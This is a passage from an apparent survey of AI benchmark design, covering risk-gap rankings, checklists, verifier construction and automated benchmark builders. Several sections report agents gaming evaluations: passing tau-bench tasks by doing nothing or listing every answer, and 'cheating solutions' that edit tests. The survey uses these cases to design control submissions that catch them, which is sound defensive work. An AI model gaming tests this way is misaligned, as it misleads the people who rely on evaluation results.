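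So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a considerable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, and newer models might help more. For work at a computer, though, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. Another benchmark of written biology questions would therefore add little to what we know about the risk in the laboratory.

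Trials can't replace benchmarks either. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes them as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, which is too long to wait for each new model. A sensible compromise is to run occasional trials to learn what benchmark scores mean, and to use the benchmark for models released between trials.

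Tests of persuasion need human participants too. *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, a shared document of project ideas, notes that people may be harder to persuade if they know what the test is about, but that not telling them may be unethical. It suggests using language models in place of people for most of the development and saving human participants for spot checks and the final experiments.

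### Ranking gaps by expected harm

In November 2024, Cabannes and Ludington, in *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?*, proposed a formula for ranking the remaining candidates. They took rough estimates of each risk's probability ($p$) and severity ($s$) from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. They then gave existing tests for the risk a score out of 10, which is $q$ here. The need for a new benchmark is

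$$\text{need} = p \times s \times (10 - q)$$

The table shows seven of the 11 risks they published.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Existing tests | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News feeds that create echo chambers | 75% | 30 | 0 | 225 |
| Concentration of power | 65% | 20 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 3 | 112 |
| Loss of control | 60% | 50 | 7 | 90 |
| Unemployment | 50% | 20 | 2 | 80 |
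| Manipulation of elections | 50% | 20 | 4 | 60 |
| Easier weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 8 | 45 |

For weapons of mass destruction, the expected severity is 0.25 × 90 = 22.5. Existing tests score 8 out of 10, so the shortfall is 2 and the need is 22.5 × 2 = 45, which ties the risk for seventh place. The only test they list for it is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions. Someone who doubts that such questions are a good measure of practical help with weapons might score the existing tests 4 instead of 8. The need would then be 22.5 × 6 = 135, and the risk would move up to second place.

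The ranking is especially sensitive to $q$ for risks that seem well tested. Lowering a score from 8 to 7 raises the need by half, but lowering it from 3 to 2 raises it by only a seventh. Cabannes and Ludington admit that their scores are subjective. The severities are debatable too, since echo chambers get 30 and autonomous weapons that kill civilians get 20.

The formula also counts the whole shortfall as the benefit of a new benchmark, but no single benchmark is likely to remove all of it. The gain is the expected severity multiplied by the number of points the new test would add to $q$. If one test could add two points for loss of control and another could add two for echo chambers, the first would be worth 60 and the second 45, which reverses their order in the table. For concentration of power, Cabannes and Ludington describe existing tests as "unassessable" and score them at 0. This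 produces a high need, but the difficulty of assessing the risk could equally be a reason not to try. For this risk, they propose an index of how many companies make the best models, which would be a useful statistic but isn't a benchmark.

A better formula would include how hard a gap is to fill and who is already working on it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) does this for security research. It draws on expert interviews and a workshop where 14 people scored possible priorities, and ranks these priorities both by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing.

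Researchers have since built tests for at least two of the five risks that most needed them. Li and colleagues list agent benchmarks for loss of control. For unemployment, Cabannes and Ludington wanted tasks from a much wider range of occupations. Remote Labor Index partly provides this by taking real projects from freelancing platforms and having people compare the AI's work with a human's.

Better estimates of probability and severity are also available. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, so that they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. If current practices continue, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion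 in losses, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach.

These estimates are a firmer basis for ranking gaps than one team's guesses, but they wouldn't settle the order. The five most severe risks have average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. When severities are that close, the order depends almost entirely on how good the existing tests are and how much a new one could improve on them, and the survey covered neither. One of the five risks is competition between developers, which a test of a model can't measure.

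### Starting from a question or a decision

Epoch AI starts from questions about AI's effect on the world and looks for benchmarks that would help answer them. Three of its nine questions are mainly economic: whether AI can do whole jobs, whether it is improving in areas where it could eventually have a large impact, and whether the gap between leading and trailing models is the same in every field. The other six are about what drives progress:

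- why benchmark scores are correlated
- whether AI can do AI research
- whether it can learn a task through practice
- how much it gains from thinking for longer
- how well its training carries over to unfamiliar tasks
- whether it can have new ideas

Some of these answers would change how people interpret other tests. For example, if a model can learn through practice after release, a test before release doesn't show the limit of what it can do. Mercor's regression suggests that economic weight already influences what gets tested, but Epoch AI's questions also lead to tests with no obvious market value, such as long board games. All nine questions concern capabilities, so they would not lead anyone to test whether models deceive their users.

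A more practical criterion is whether a score would change what somebody does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluation results are not a measure of risk on their own, and that there is little guidance on using them to judge it. A benchmark is easier to justify when someone already needs its results to make a decision. Many developers have published safety frameworks that promise precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. As the *long list* notes, these often name an ability without specifying a detailed test for it.

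Regulators also have to decide which evaluations are worth requiring. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that EU law also limits what the regulator can demand. The regulator can require an evaluation only if it gives meaningful information about the risk, no equally informative test has a lower burden, and the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

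One suggestion is to start with cheap tests and move to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. For example, to assess the risk that an attacker uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in software, evaluators could start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the sections of code that contain the flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but one that passes might not be able to find the flaws on its own. BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and seems to be the most expensive of the three.

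A regulator that follows this approach has a gap wherever the cheap tests no longer rule out the risk and nobody has built the next test. In cybersecurity, where models have improved quickly, the missing tests are likely to be the expensive ones. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that good security benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive to build, and that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

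### What funders and researchers ask for

The funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published a call for proposals in 2025, *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, after an earlier call for agent benchmarks had led to $25 million in grants. The funder wanted tests of four kinds of ability:

- AI research and development
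- mastering unfamiliar, hostile environments
- undermining human oversight
- carrying out cyberattacks from start to finish

Applicants who wanted to test a different ability had to explain how it could lead to a catastrophe. The funder also wanted tests that can "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Such tests probably require tasks that take world-class experts days or more.

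Coefficient Giving and Epoch AI both give AI research a high priority, but it isn't among the 11 risks that Cabannes and Ludington published. A reader objected that rapid self-improvement would make every other risk worse. Cabannes and Ludington agreed, and suggested accounting for this by raising the probability of each risk. But if all the probabilities rose by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same and still leave out AI research.

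In its 2026 call for new tests, Google DeepMind chose which abilities to target mainly by the size of the evaluation gap. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists ten cognitive abilities and announces $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, executive functions such as planning, and social cognition. Participants had one month, which suits tests that are quick to build.

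The *long list* is useful for someone with limited time because it estimates the difficulty and duration of most of its projects. Improving an existing benchmark could take from two days to a month. A trial of how much AI speeds up AI researchers could take three to nine months, and finding out whether biology benchmarks predict success in the laboratory would take at least several months. The shorter projects often improve existing tests, which can be just as valuable as creating new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for better methods to close the gap between benchmark results and how systems behave in the real world.

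### Why gaps persist

Wang and colleagues compared agent benchmarks with human jobs and suggested that designers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. Listwan (2024), in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, adds that most benchmarks test commercially valuable abilities, and that companies may hesitate to draw attention to dangerous ones. Safety benchmarks are no longer rare, but Yu and colleagues found that most of them test familiar problems, so the shortage is mainly of tests for dangers that are harder to define.

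Incentives help explain this. A researcher can gain more prestige from a good result on a famous benchmark than from designing a new one that nobody may use. A company has little reason to build a test that makes its own model look bad. Governments have better reasons to want such tests but often lack the technical skill to build them.

A *benchmark roadmap*, which identifies the kinds of tests that will be valuable in future and the work that has to come first, could help researchers start the slow conceptual work before anyone urgently needs the tests. For example, a roadmap for honesty might begin with defining what it means for a model to believe something, because without a definition a test can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. Funders can also coordinate research to reduce overlap. In 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation told applicants that it was unlikely to fund proposals that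 overlapped heavily with a suite of benchmarks it was planning.

### Whether measuring a dangerous ability advances it

Some people think researchers should leave certain gaps unfilled. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, a February 2026 forum discussion about whether benchmarks do more good than harm, Michael Dickens argues that benchmarks speed up AI development. He says they make progress more visible, which attracts investment, and help companies improve their models. Another participant adds that companies compete for the top score, and doubts that a benchmark result will ever alarm the public enough to change policy.

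One reply, in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, is that the leading companies probably have internal benchmarks already, so a public one would give them little advantage while showing everyone else how fast AI is advancing. This is a good reply for companies that can afford their own tests, but a public benchmark may still help smaller developers.

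The danger of starting a race also depends on the ability being tested. Few companies want a model that is better at helping people obtain pathogens, so a test of this is unlikely to start one. But every developer wants to automate AI research, so the objection is strongest there, and this is one of the abilities that funders and researchers most want to measure.

Designers can reduce the risk by choosing what a benchmark rewards. BioTIER has 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. A company that competes for a high score on both parts makes its model safer without making it less useful to biologists.

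A benchmark may also reveal sensitive material. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing dangerous capabilities as a shared interest, but warns that methods for drawing out *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Designers have three main ways to deal with this risk.

**Private test sets** keep some or all of their items unpublished. Coefficient Giving asked for them mainly to prevent contamination, but they also keep dangerous details out of public view. They don't stop companies from competing for high scores.

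**Restricted access** lets only selected people use the test. Marshall and colleagues offer BioTIER to developers to use before they release a model, and publish models' refusal rates in a public tracker. But outsiders can't easily check whether the items are sound.

**Proxy tasks** test knowledge related to the danger without asking for anything very harmful. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) used WMDP's chemistry questions as a proxy. Models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, so their scores gave a minimum estimate of what they knew beneath their safeguards. But the safer a proxy is to publish, the further it tends to be from the actual harm. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 73 of the 77 participants with access to models didn't complete the core tasks, even though the models did very well on biology benchmarks and had their safety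 filters turned off.

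## Checklists, templates and shared software for designers

Mercor's map shows that benchmarks hardly test the work of court clerks. A designer who wants to fill that gap has to decide what to claim about models' ability to do the job, find tasks whose results would support that claim, and write a verifier that people can trust. Checklists, templates and shared software help more with the engineering than with deciding what to measure.

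### The BetterBench checklist

*BetterBench* was the first structured assessment of benchmark quality. It drew 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. It then scored 24 benchmarks on each criterion, giving 15 points if the benchmark fully met it, 10 if it partly did, 5 if the benchmark's documents only mentioned the subject and 0 otherwise. It considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

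| Stage | Example of a criterion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Experts in the field took part | 10.8 |
| Implementation | A script reproduces the published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | The licence is stated | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Users can report problems | 9.6 |

Implementation was the weakest stage. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy way to reproduce the published results, and four more had scripts for only some of them. Fourteen reported no repeated runs, significance tests or other measure of uncertainty. MMLU scored lowest, at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Developers were reporting results on both benchmarks side by side without mentioning the difference in quality.

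All the criteria count equally, so adding a contact address raises a benchmark's score as much as involving experts. The team also did not judge whether each benchmark measures what it claims to, because doing so would take specialists in every field. A test for court clerks could therefore get full marks and still measure little more than reading comprehension.

The team set up a website to publish further assessments, but there is little public evidence of how many designers have used the checklist. Other researchers have since written more specialised checklists, including eight recommendations on validity by Bean and colleagues and a safety checklist by Yu and colleagues. For agents, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) has a three-part checklist covering whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether the verifier detects success,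 and whether the designers report known weaknesses.

### Evidence-centred design

A checklist describes a good benchmark but doesn't explain how to get from a job to a task. Educational testing has a template for this, called evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed around 2000. The designer answers three questions in order:

1. What do we want to be able to claim about the test-taker?
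2. What would we have to observe to support that claim?
3. What task would let us observe it?

The designer then asks what else could explain each observation. If a model could produce the same result by guessing or copying, the task needs to change.

For the court clerks, the claim starts with a construct statement:

> This is the ability to check newly filed civil documents against a court's written rules, return those with defects, and enter the rest in the docket (the official list of filings in each case). It does not include helping people at the counter, working in the courtroom or reading handwriting.

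The second sentence matters as much as the first because it stops people from citing the score as evidence about the whole job. The template then divides the claim into parts.

| Claim | Evidence | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model notices defects | It returns defective documents and names the rule each one breaks | Defective documents mixed with valid ones |
| It doesn't turn away valid documents | It accepts one that looks wrong but isn't | A deadline that moves because of a public holiday |
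| It keeps accurate records | The docket has the right new entries and nothing else has changed | A working copy of the case database |

Multiple-choice questions about filing rules would be much easier to write, but the table shows that they could provide some evidence for the first two claims and none for the third.

### Four positions on agentic benchmarks

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) is the newest general guide for designers and covers agentic benchmarks. The four positions it defends are useful but don't suit every gap.

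**Tasks should have business or industrial value.** Checking court filings qualifies because courts pay people to do it, but many safety tests would not, because they measure behavior nobody pays for, such as an agent colluding with other agents.

**Domain experts should write the tasks, or at least specify them.** An outsider wouldn't know which defects are common or which mistakes do the most harm. This advice is sound, though Steunebrink, who gives it, works for Toptal, which supplies vetted specialists and so has a commercial interest in it. Experts are expensive, so the benchmarks they write tend to be small. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, drafted in 2022, recommends at least a few thousand items so that a 1% improvement is detectable. Toptal's coding benchmark has 100 tasks, and the 3.6-point gap between its top two models is not statistically significant.

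**Tasks should be about as hard as the best models can manage**, because these are the most informative for comparing those models. But they are a poor sample of a job, since much of any job is routine. If models already handle most filings correctly, a benchmark of only the hard ones would greatly understate how much of a clerk's work they can do.

**Results should show where a model fails as well as its average score.** The Center for AI Safety gives nearly the opposite advice, to report as few numbers as possible, because researchers are more likely to use a benchmark with a single score. A designer can follow both recommendations by publishing one main score with a breakdown beneath it. For the clerks, the breakdown would separate missed defects from valid documents that the model wrongly returned.

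Steunebrink identifies two main engineering bottlenecks, the environment and the rubric. The environment must have working tools, keep runs separate, stay stable over time and resist tampering. The rubric is the list of criteria for grading an agent's work. The guide combines its recommendations in a five-stage blueprint for the life of a benchmark.

One of the guide's two illustrations is Toptal's coding benchmark, which Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. Steunebrink is also a co-author of that paper, and the team followed a five-stage process of its own:

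1. Engineers propose and build tasks in codebases they know.
2. They write a grader for each task.
3. The team tests the grader, and a senior engineer reviews the task.
4. The team checks for contamination, including overlap with 93 public datasets.
5. The team selects difficult tasks and runs the models under fixed conditions.

### Writing a task

Vrdoljak and colleagues had task authors submit a short draft before building anything, with the exact version of the code, the request to the agent and a plan for grading. Reviewers rejected drafts that told the agent how to do the work, relied only on an LLM judge or set a problem the author hadn't solved. Reviewing drafts this early catches many mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Even a small benchmark takes a lot of work, since 39 experts helped write tasks but the final 100 came from only 17 of them.

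The team also told authors that good sources of difficulty include connecting several parts of a system, weighing real trade-offs and discovering a project's unwritten conventions. A task should not be hard because the agent lacks a necessary fact, or because the grader accepts only one solution, which the instructions don't mention. The `get_annotation` item in SWE-bench Verified was unfair for this last reason.

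An invented task for the court clerks could follow the same rules. The agent receives 12 documents that arrived at a county court on Friday 27 November 2026, along with the court's 40 filing rules, its holiday calendar and a copy of its case database. It must accept or return each document, name the rule that each returned document breaks, and enter the accepted ones in the docket. Seven documents are valid, and the other five each break one rule, for example because a signature is missing or the fee is wrong.

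One of the valid documents is a defendant's reply to a lawsuit that looks a day late. The defendant received the papers on 5 November and had 21 days to reply, but 26 November was Thanksgiving, and the rules move a deadline that falls on a holiday to the next working day. This case is hard but fair, because the folder contains everything the agent needs. In a real benchmark, working clerks would write the documents and the answer key.

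### Building the verifier

Steunebrink classifies rubric criteria along four axes. The table gives a plain reading of each and applies it to the clerk task.

| Axis | Question for the designer | Clerk task |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation surface | Which part of the agent's work does the criterion examine? | The list of decisions and the final database |
| Verification mechanism | Does a program, an LLM judge or a person check it? | A program compares both with the clerks' key |
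| Scoring semantics | How does the result affect the score? | Each document counts, but altering an old record gives zero |
| Criterion origin | Where does the criterion come from? | The court's rules and the clerks' experience |

The guide calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that a choice on one doesn't restrict the choices on the others. For example, either a program or a person could check the same database. Filling in the table for every criterion can also reveal an imbalance, such as a rubric that covers only an agent's final report and not the records the agent changed.

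ExpertCrowd-SWE shows how much the scoring rule matters. Each criterion has a score $c_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. A *gate* is a condition that the agent must meet to get any credit, such as leaving the project's own tests alone. A *blocker* is an essential requirement that limits the score to a cap, $\kappa$, if the agent fails it. The score for a run is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

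An agent that earns 0.85 but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.6 gets 0.6. Partial credit also makes it easier to tell weaker models apart. Four of the seven models got full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but their average scores with partial credit ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%.

Some criteria are too vague for anyone to apply consistently. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) removed criteria that depend on taste, rely on missing information, or combine several conditions. Two groups of people then labelled the remaining criteria independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Designers can apply the same filter before choosing a judge.

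### Testing the verifier with control submissions

A control submission is a prepared piece of work whose correct score the designer already knows. The simplest are a correct solution and an untouched environment. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the software refuses to build a task unless the reference solution scores exactly 1 and both an untouched copy of the code and a change that only adds a comment score 0. Many tasks have further controls:

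- 35 have a different valid solution, which must pass.
- 30 have a cheating solution, such as one that edits the tests, which must fail.
- 42 have a lazy or empty solution, which must score low.

For the clerk task, the correct control is the work of a clerk who did not write the answer key. This clerk handles the documents in a different order, which shouldn't affect the score. The cheating control is a script that accepts all 12 documents without reading them and copies their details into the docket.

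Suppose the first version of the verifier simply counts the documents that the agent handles correctly. The clerk gets 100%, but the script gets 7 out of 12, or 58%, for doing no checking at all. A better rule is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{valid documents accepted and entered correctly}}{7} \times \frac{\text{defective documents returned with the right rule}}{5}$$

The clerk still gets 1, but the script now gets 0, as would a script that returned everything. An agent that correctly handles six of the valid documents and four of the defective ones gets 0.69. The program accepts only the exact rule that a document breaks, so an agent can't pass by listing all 40 rules every time.

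Real benchmarks have had the same faults. The checklist team's slides, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that agents could pass some tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by doing nothing or by listing every possible answer. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a guide from the AI platform Hugging Face, describes tasks in which the agent had to fit curves to measurements of graphene and report a ratio that indicates defects. A script that only read off the heights of the peaks got the ratio right in all eight tasks, so the designers added a check on the fitted values for each peak.

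Controls catch only the cheats that somebody has thought of. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 advises designers to consider every way of raising the score, because developers and models will eventually find the easiest one. Designers could turn each of these ways into a control submission.

### Deciding which items to keep

Designers often use a pilot to remove easy items. In *SciDocBench* (2026), a test of understanding scientific papers, question writers run each question once on four models and can submit it only if at least one model gets it wrong. This rule lets faulty items through more easily than sound ones, because when the writer's own answer is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong. Vrdoljak and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring task writers to investigate any task on which a frontier model scores zero in all five trial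 runs.

Another check uses models whose relative strength is already known. In *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a team at Meta tested whether candidate benchmarks ranked such models in the expected order. Five deliberately broken graders failed the team's checks. The team rightly describes passing as necessary but not sufficient, because a test of general reasoning could produce the same ranking without measuring anything about court filings.

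Designers also have to read transcripts. In the graphene example, gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times, and in 11 of those cases it had produced no results file. Only two failures came from a bad fit, so the score alone would have been misleading about what was difficult for the model.

A pilot rule for the clerk task could combine these checks:

1. Two clerks who did not write the item attempt it separately. If either disagrees with the key, the author corrects the item or drops it.
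2. A weaker and a stronger model each attempt it five times. If the weaker one does better on average, a clerk rereads the item. Five runs are too few to justify dropping it automatically.
3. Someone reads the transcript of every run that scores zero, in case the environment or the verifier is at fault.

An item that survives all three stays in the benchmark, even if every model gets it right. This departs from Steunebrink's advice on difficulty, because the aim here is to learn how much of the work the models can do. Designers who want to compare the best models could report the hardest items separately.

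### What Inspect and Harbor supply

Without shared software, every designer would have to write code to query models, isolate runs, handle crashes and save results. Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, does most of this for many kinds of evaluation. Harbor, from the team behind the agentic benchmark Terminal-Bench, is designed to evaluate agents that work in containers (isolated copies of a computer environment).

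| | Inspect | Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer writes | A dataset, a choice of how the model should work on each item, and a scoring rule | For each task, an instruction, a recipe for the environment, tests and usually a reference solution |
| What the framework supplies | Connections to many companies' models, ready-made agents and scorers, sandboxes and a log viewer | A fresh container for each run, connections to existing agents, parallel runs and collection of scores |

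For the clerk task, Harbor could give every run a clean copy of the database, so that one agent's docket entries don't affect the next run. It could also run the reference solution to check that the task works. The designer would still need to write the 12 documents, the 40 rules, the answer key and the program that compares the agent's work with the key. Ghosh's main argument for shared tools in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026) is that they leave designers more time for validation and for work that needs their expertise.

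Frameworks can also help with verifiers. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) describes Harbor's RewardKit, in which the verifier works inside the environment and can respond to what it finds there. This would help in grading work too open-ended for a simple comparison, such as a clerk's letter explaining why the court returned a document. The designer would still need control submissions to check whether the verifier grades such letters sensibly.

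The software can affect the score too. PyTorchKR cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points when researchers kept the same OpenAI model but switched the program that runs it as an agent. The gap shrank when they allowed more time per task, so the audit attributes the gap to time limits rather than ability. A shared framework makes results easier to compare only if people also use the same agent program and limits.

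A framework also makes bad benchmarks as easy to run as good ones. *BetterBench* criticised Inspect for including both MMLU and GPQA, since users might not realise how much the two differ in quality.

### Documentation and maintenance

Frameworks record many of the details that other people need to repeat a test, but designers often leave them out of their papers. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on five things: the identity of the benchmark, the software that ran the models, the model settings, the cost and the breakdown of failures. The average was 0.38 out of 1 for eight agentic benchmarks and 0.66 for four older, static ones. None of the eight agentic papers gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the container image used. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are rough, but it's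 fairly easy to tell whether a paper states a cost.

Documentation for the clerk benchmark should include those details, along with the construct statement and the number of clerks who checked each item. It should also mention that the court is invented, because real courts have different rules and a model might do worse with a messier rulebook.

Maintenance is harder to reduce to a checklist. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop AI safety benchmarks, asked them how they would respond if people online began to discuss eating disorders in new words that their dataset didn't contain. The old items would still work, but they would no longer represent the problem. The clerk benchmark is partly protected from this because each task comes with its own rules and fees. But if courts began to use software that automatically rejects unsigned documents, the task would stop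 resembling a clerk's work.

The Center for AI Safety advises against updating a benchmark frequently because updates make scores hard to compare over time. *BetterBench* recommends numbering each version, which lets designers fix faults without mixing old and new results. Numbering is the better policy for agentic benchmarks because people find so many faults in them after release.

### Whether checklists improve benchmarks

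There is hardly any before-and-after evidence. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives the only clear example. Applying its checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. That is a large improvement, but it concerns one benchmark, and Yuxuan Zhu led the work on both the checklist and CVE-Bench. Someone who knows both may find faults that other designers using the checklist would miss.

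The checklist is good at finding faults. When the team applied it to ten agentic benchmarks, more than half had flaws in how the designers had implemented the tasks, and more than half didn't address known limits of their scoring methods. For eight of the ten, the designers hadn't acknowledged weaknesses in the design or implementation. But finding faults in finished benchmarks doesn't show that designers would have avoided them if they'd had the checklist.

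*BetterBench* found that benchmarks that scored better on design also tended to score better on implementation, documentation and maintenance (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't show that following the checklist helps, since careful teams probably do all of these things well anyway. A fair test would be to give a checklist to a random half of a group of design teams, then have experts look for faults in all the resulting benchmarks without knowing which teams had used it. Nobody appears to have run such a trial.

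The case for control submissions is stronger because each one directly tests for a particular fault. In the clerk example, a script of a few lines showed that the first scoring rule would give 58% to an agent that checked nothing.

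## Systems that build a benchmark from a description

Even the small court-clerk benchmark would require a lot of work from clerks and a programmer. A benchmark builder is a system of language models and tools that takes a description, does most of this work, and produces a benchmark that other people can run. Builders differ most in where they get the correct answers, which largely determines which mistakes they can't catch.

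### The common pipeline

Most builders follow some version of these seven steps, though some skip one or return to an earlier one.

1. **Interpret the request.** A language model turns a loose description into definite requirements. For "checking court filings", it would have to decide which documents count and what the agent may do with them.
2. **Find or generate material.** The system searches datasets, code repositories or manuals, or invents the material itself.
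3. **Write the tasks.** A model turns each piece of material into an instruction or question.
4. **Build the verifier.** This can be an answer key, a set of tests or a list of required and forbidden actions.
5. **Run trial models.** Their answers show which items are too easy, too hard or faulty.
6. **Filter.** The system repairs or drops items that fail its checks.
7. **Package.** It puts the items and the verifier behind one set of commands.

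Mistakes in the first step do the most damage because a system that misreads the request will usually repeat the error in every item, whereas a tired human writer might misread it in only a few.

AutoBencher and BenchBuilder, both from 2024, are early examples. AutoBencher started from a list of desired properties, such as difficulty, and searched for topics that would produce questions with those properties. It wrote the questions from retrieved documents, so the model writing the answer key had information that the tested models lacked. BenchBuilder started from real requests that people had typed into Chatbot Arena and used a language model to select the demanding ones. An LLM judge graded the answers. Both systems produced questions rather than environments for an agent to act in.

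### Reusing data that people have already labelled

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchHarness, which builds new tests from existing labelled datasets. The user describes the test in a sentence or two and specifies the number of items. One request was for a test of whether a model can follow a particular speaker when several people talk at once.

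A planner splits the request into one to three subtasks, finds datasets that could support each, and decides how many examples to take from each dataset. An executor then works through the examples one at a time. It considers two or three ways to turn an example into a question, picks one, and writes the question and answer. It can search the web for extra facts or alter the material, such as by turning text into speech or adding a song in the background. A reviewing model checks the draft, the system can repair it once, and a final review accepts or rejects it. Each candidate question therefore takes at least five steps that call a model.

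In one case, BenchHarness started with a dataset's photograph of a German Shepherd, labeled with the breed. It looked up the breed's traditional job, keeping grazing sheep inside a boundary, and wrote a question about dividing herding duties between the dog and its human handlers. The question built on the original label, and a model worked out the new answer.

The system can run further rounds guided by a trial model. It looks at valid items the model got wrong, tries to work out what misled it, and uses this to build a harder set. Fourteen of the team's 16 benchmarks went through one or two such rounds, always with a Qwen model in the trial role. This probably biases the results somewhat against that model, so a fair comparison would leave it out.

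The 16 benchmarks have 200 items each and cover images, speech and combinations of the two. Human reviewers read 50 items from each and judged that 99.6% required the requested ability. People also checked all 3,200 answers and found 98.2% of the items correct, leaving about 59 faulty ones. This error rate is very low, but GPT-6.1 Sol, which built the benchmarks, also helped people check the answers, so they may well have accepted some of its mistakes. Two LLM judges also gave very high ratings, but they read transcripts of the audio items, so their ratings don't measure whether a listener could make out the words.

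Xiong and colleagues could compare the new items with the original ones for six benchmarks. Models scored 80% to 100% on the originals and 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on the new items, which also separated the models better. But GPT-6.1 Sol, which built the new benchmarks, scored 91.5% to 98.5% on the seven that use only images and text. These scores may be high partly because the model was graded against its own answer key. Either way, these seven benchmarks leave little room to measure models stronger than GPT-6.1 Sol.

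The elaborate procedure seems to help. The team compared it with a single agent given the same request and the same tools for altering material, using four different models as builders. On a 100-point scale, the LLM judges' average rating for whether items test the requested ability rose from 78.2 with the single agent to 92.1 with the full procedure. Their rating for the validity of the answers rose less, from 91.2 to 95.8. The main benefit was therefore to keep the items focused on the requested ability, which matters a great deal to someone trying to fill a particular gap.

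### Building coding tasks from a specification

For software, a builder can run the code instead of asking a model whether an answer is right. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) uses this approach to build benchmarks from a written specification. The specification, which averaged 1,291 words in four trials, describes the task, what each item must contain, where to look for material and what counts as success. For program repair, each item needs a real bug from a public Java project and, as in SWE-bench Verified, a test that passes only after the fix.

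A language model first turns the specification into search rules. "Popular", for example, becomes at least 100 stars on GitHub, the site where the projects are stored. Without a shared rule, one search agent might accept a project with 100 stars while another requires 1,000. The model also writes a construction plan, and a second model checks both documents. If the two models can't resolve a problem, the system returns it to the researcher.

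Search agents then look for candidates, and construction agents turn these into working items. For a bug, an agent has to separate the developer's fix from the developer's test, install the right software and write scripts to run everything. The system checks the agent's report that the item works by copying the files into a fresh container and running the scripts again. This check caught problems in 108 of the 198 items the system eventually built. The most common problem was a build that relied on something left over in the agent's own container.

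Bouzenia and Pradel asked for 50 items for each of four tasks. They checked every item against seven criteria, including whether its source is real, whether it meets the specification and whether it gives the expected result.

| Task | Items built | Met all criteria | Model cost per item | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a bug | 50 | 47 | $0.77 | 45 |
| Writing a test that reproduces a reported problem | 50 | 39 | $0.60 | 21 |
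| Finding compiler settings that speed up a program | 50 | 49 | $1.26 | 15 |
| Fixing a warning from a code-checking tool | 48 | 45 | $0.52 | 64 |

The search and construction for all 198 items cost about $156, not counting the researchers' time. The researchers revised their specifications up to six times in response to the system's feedback. They also knew the system well, so other people might find it harder to write a good specification.

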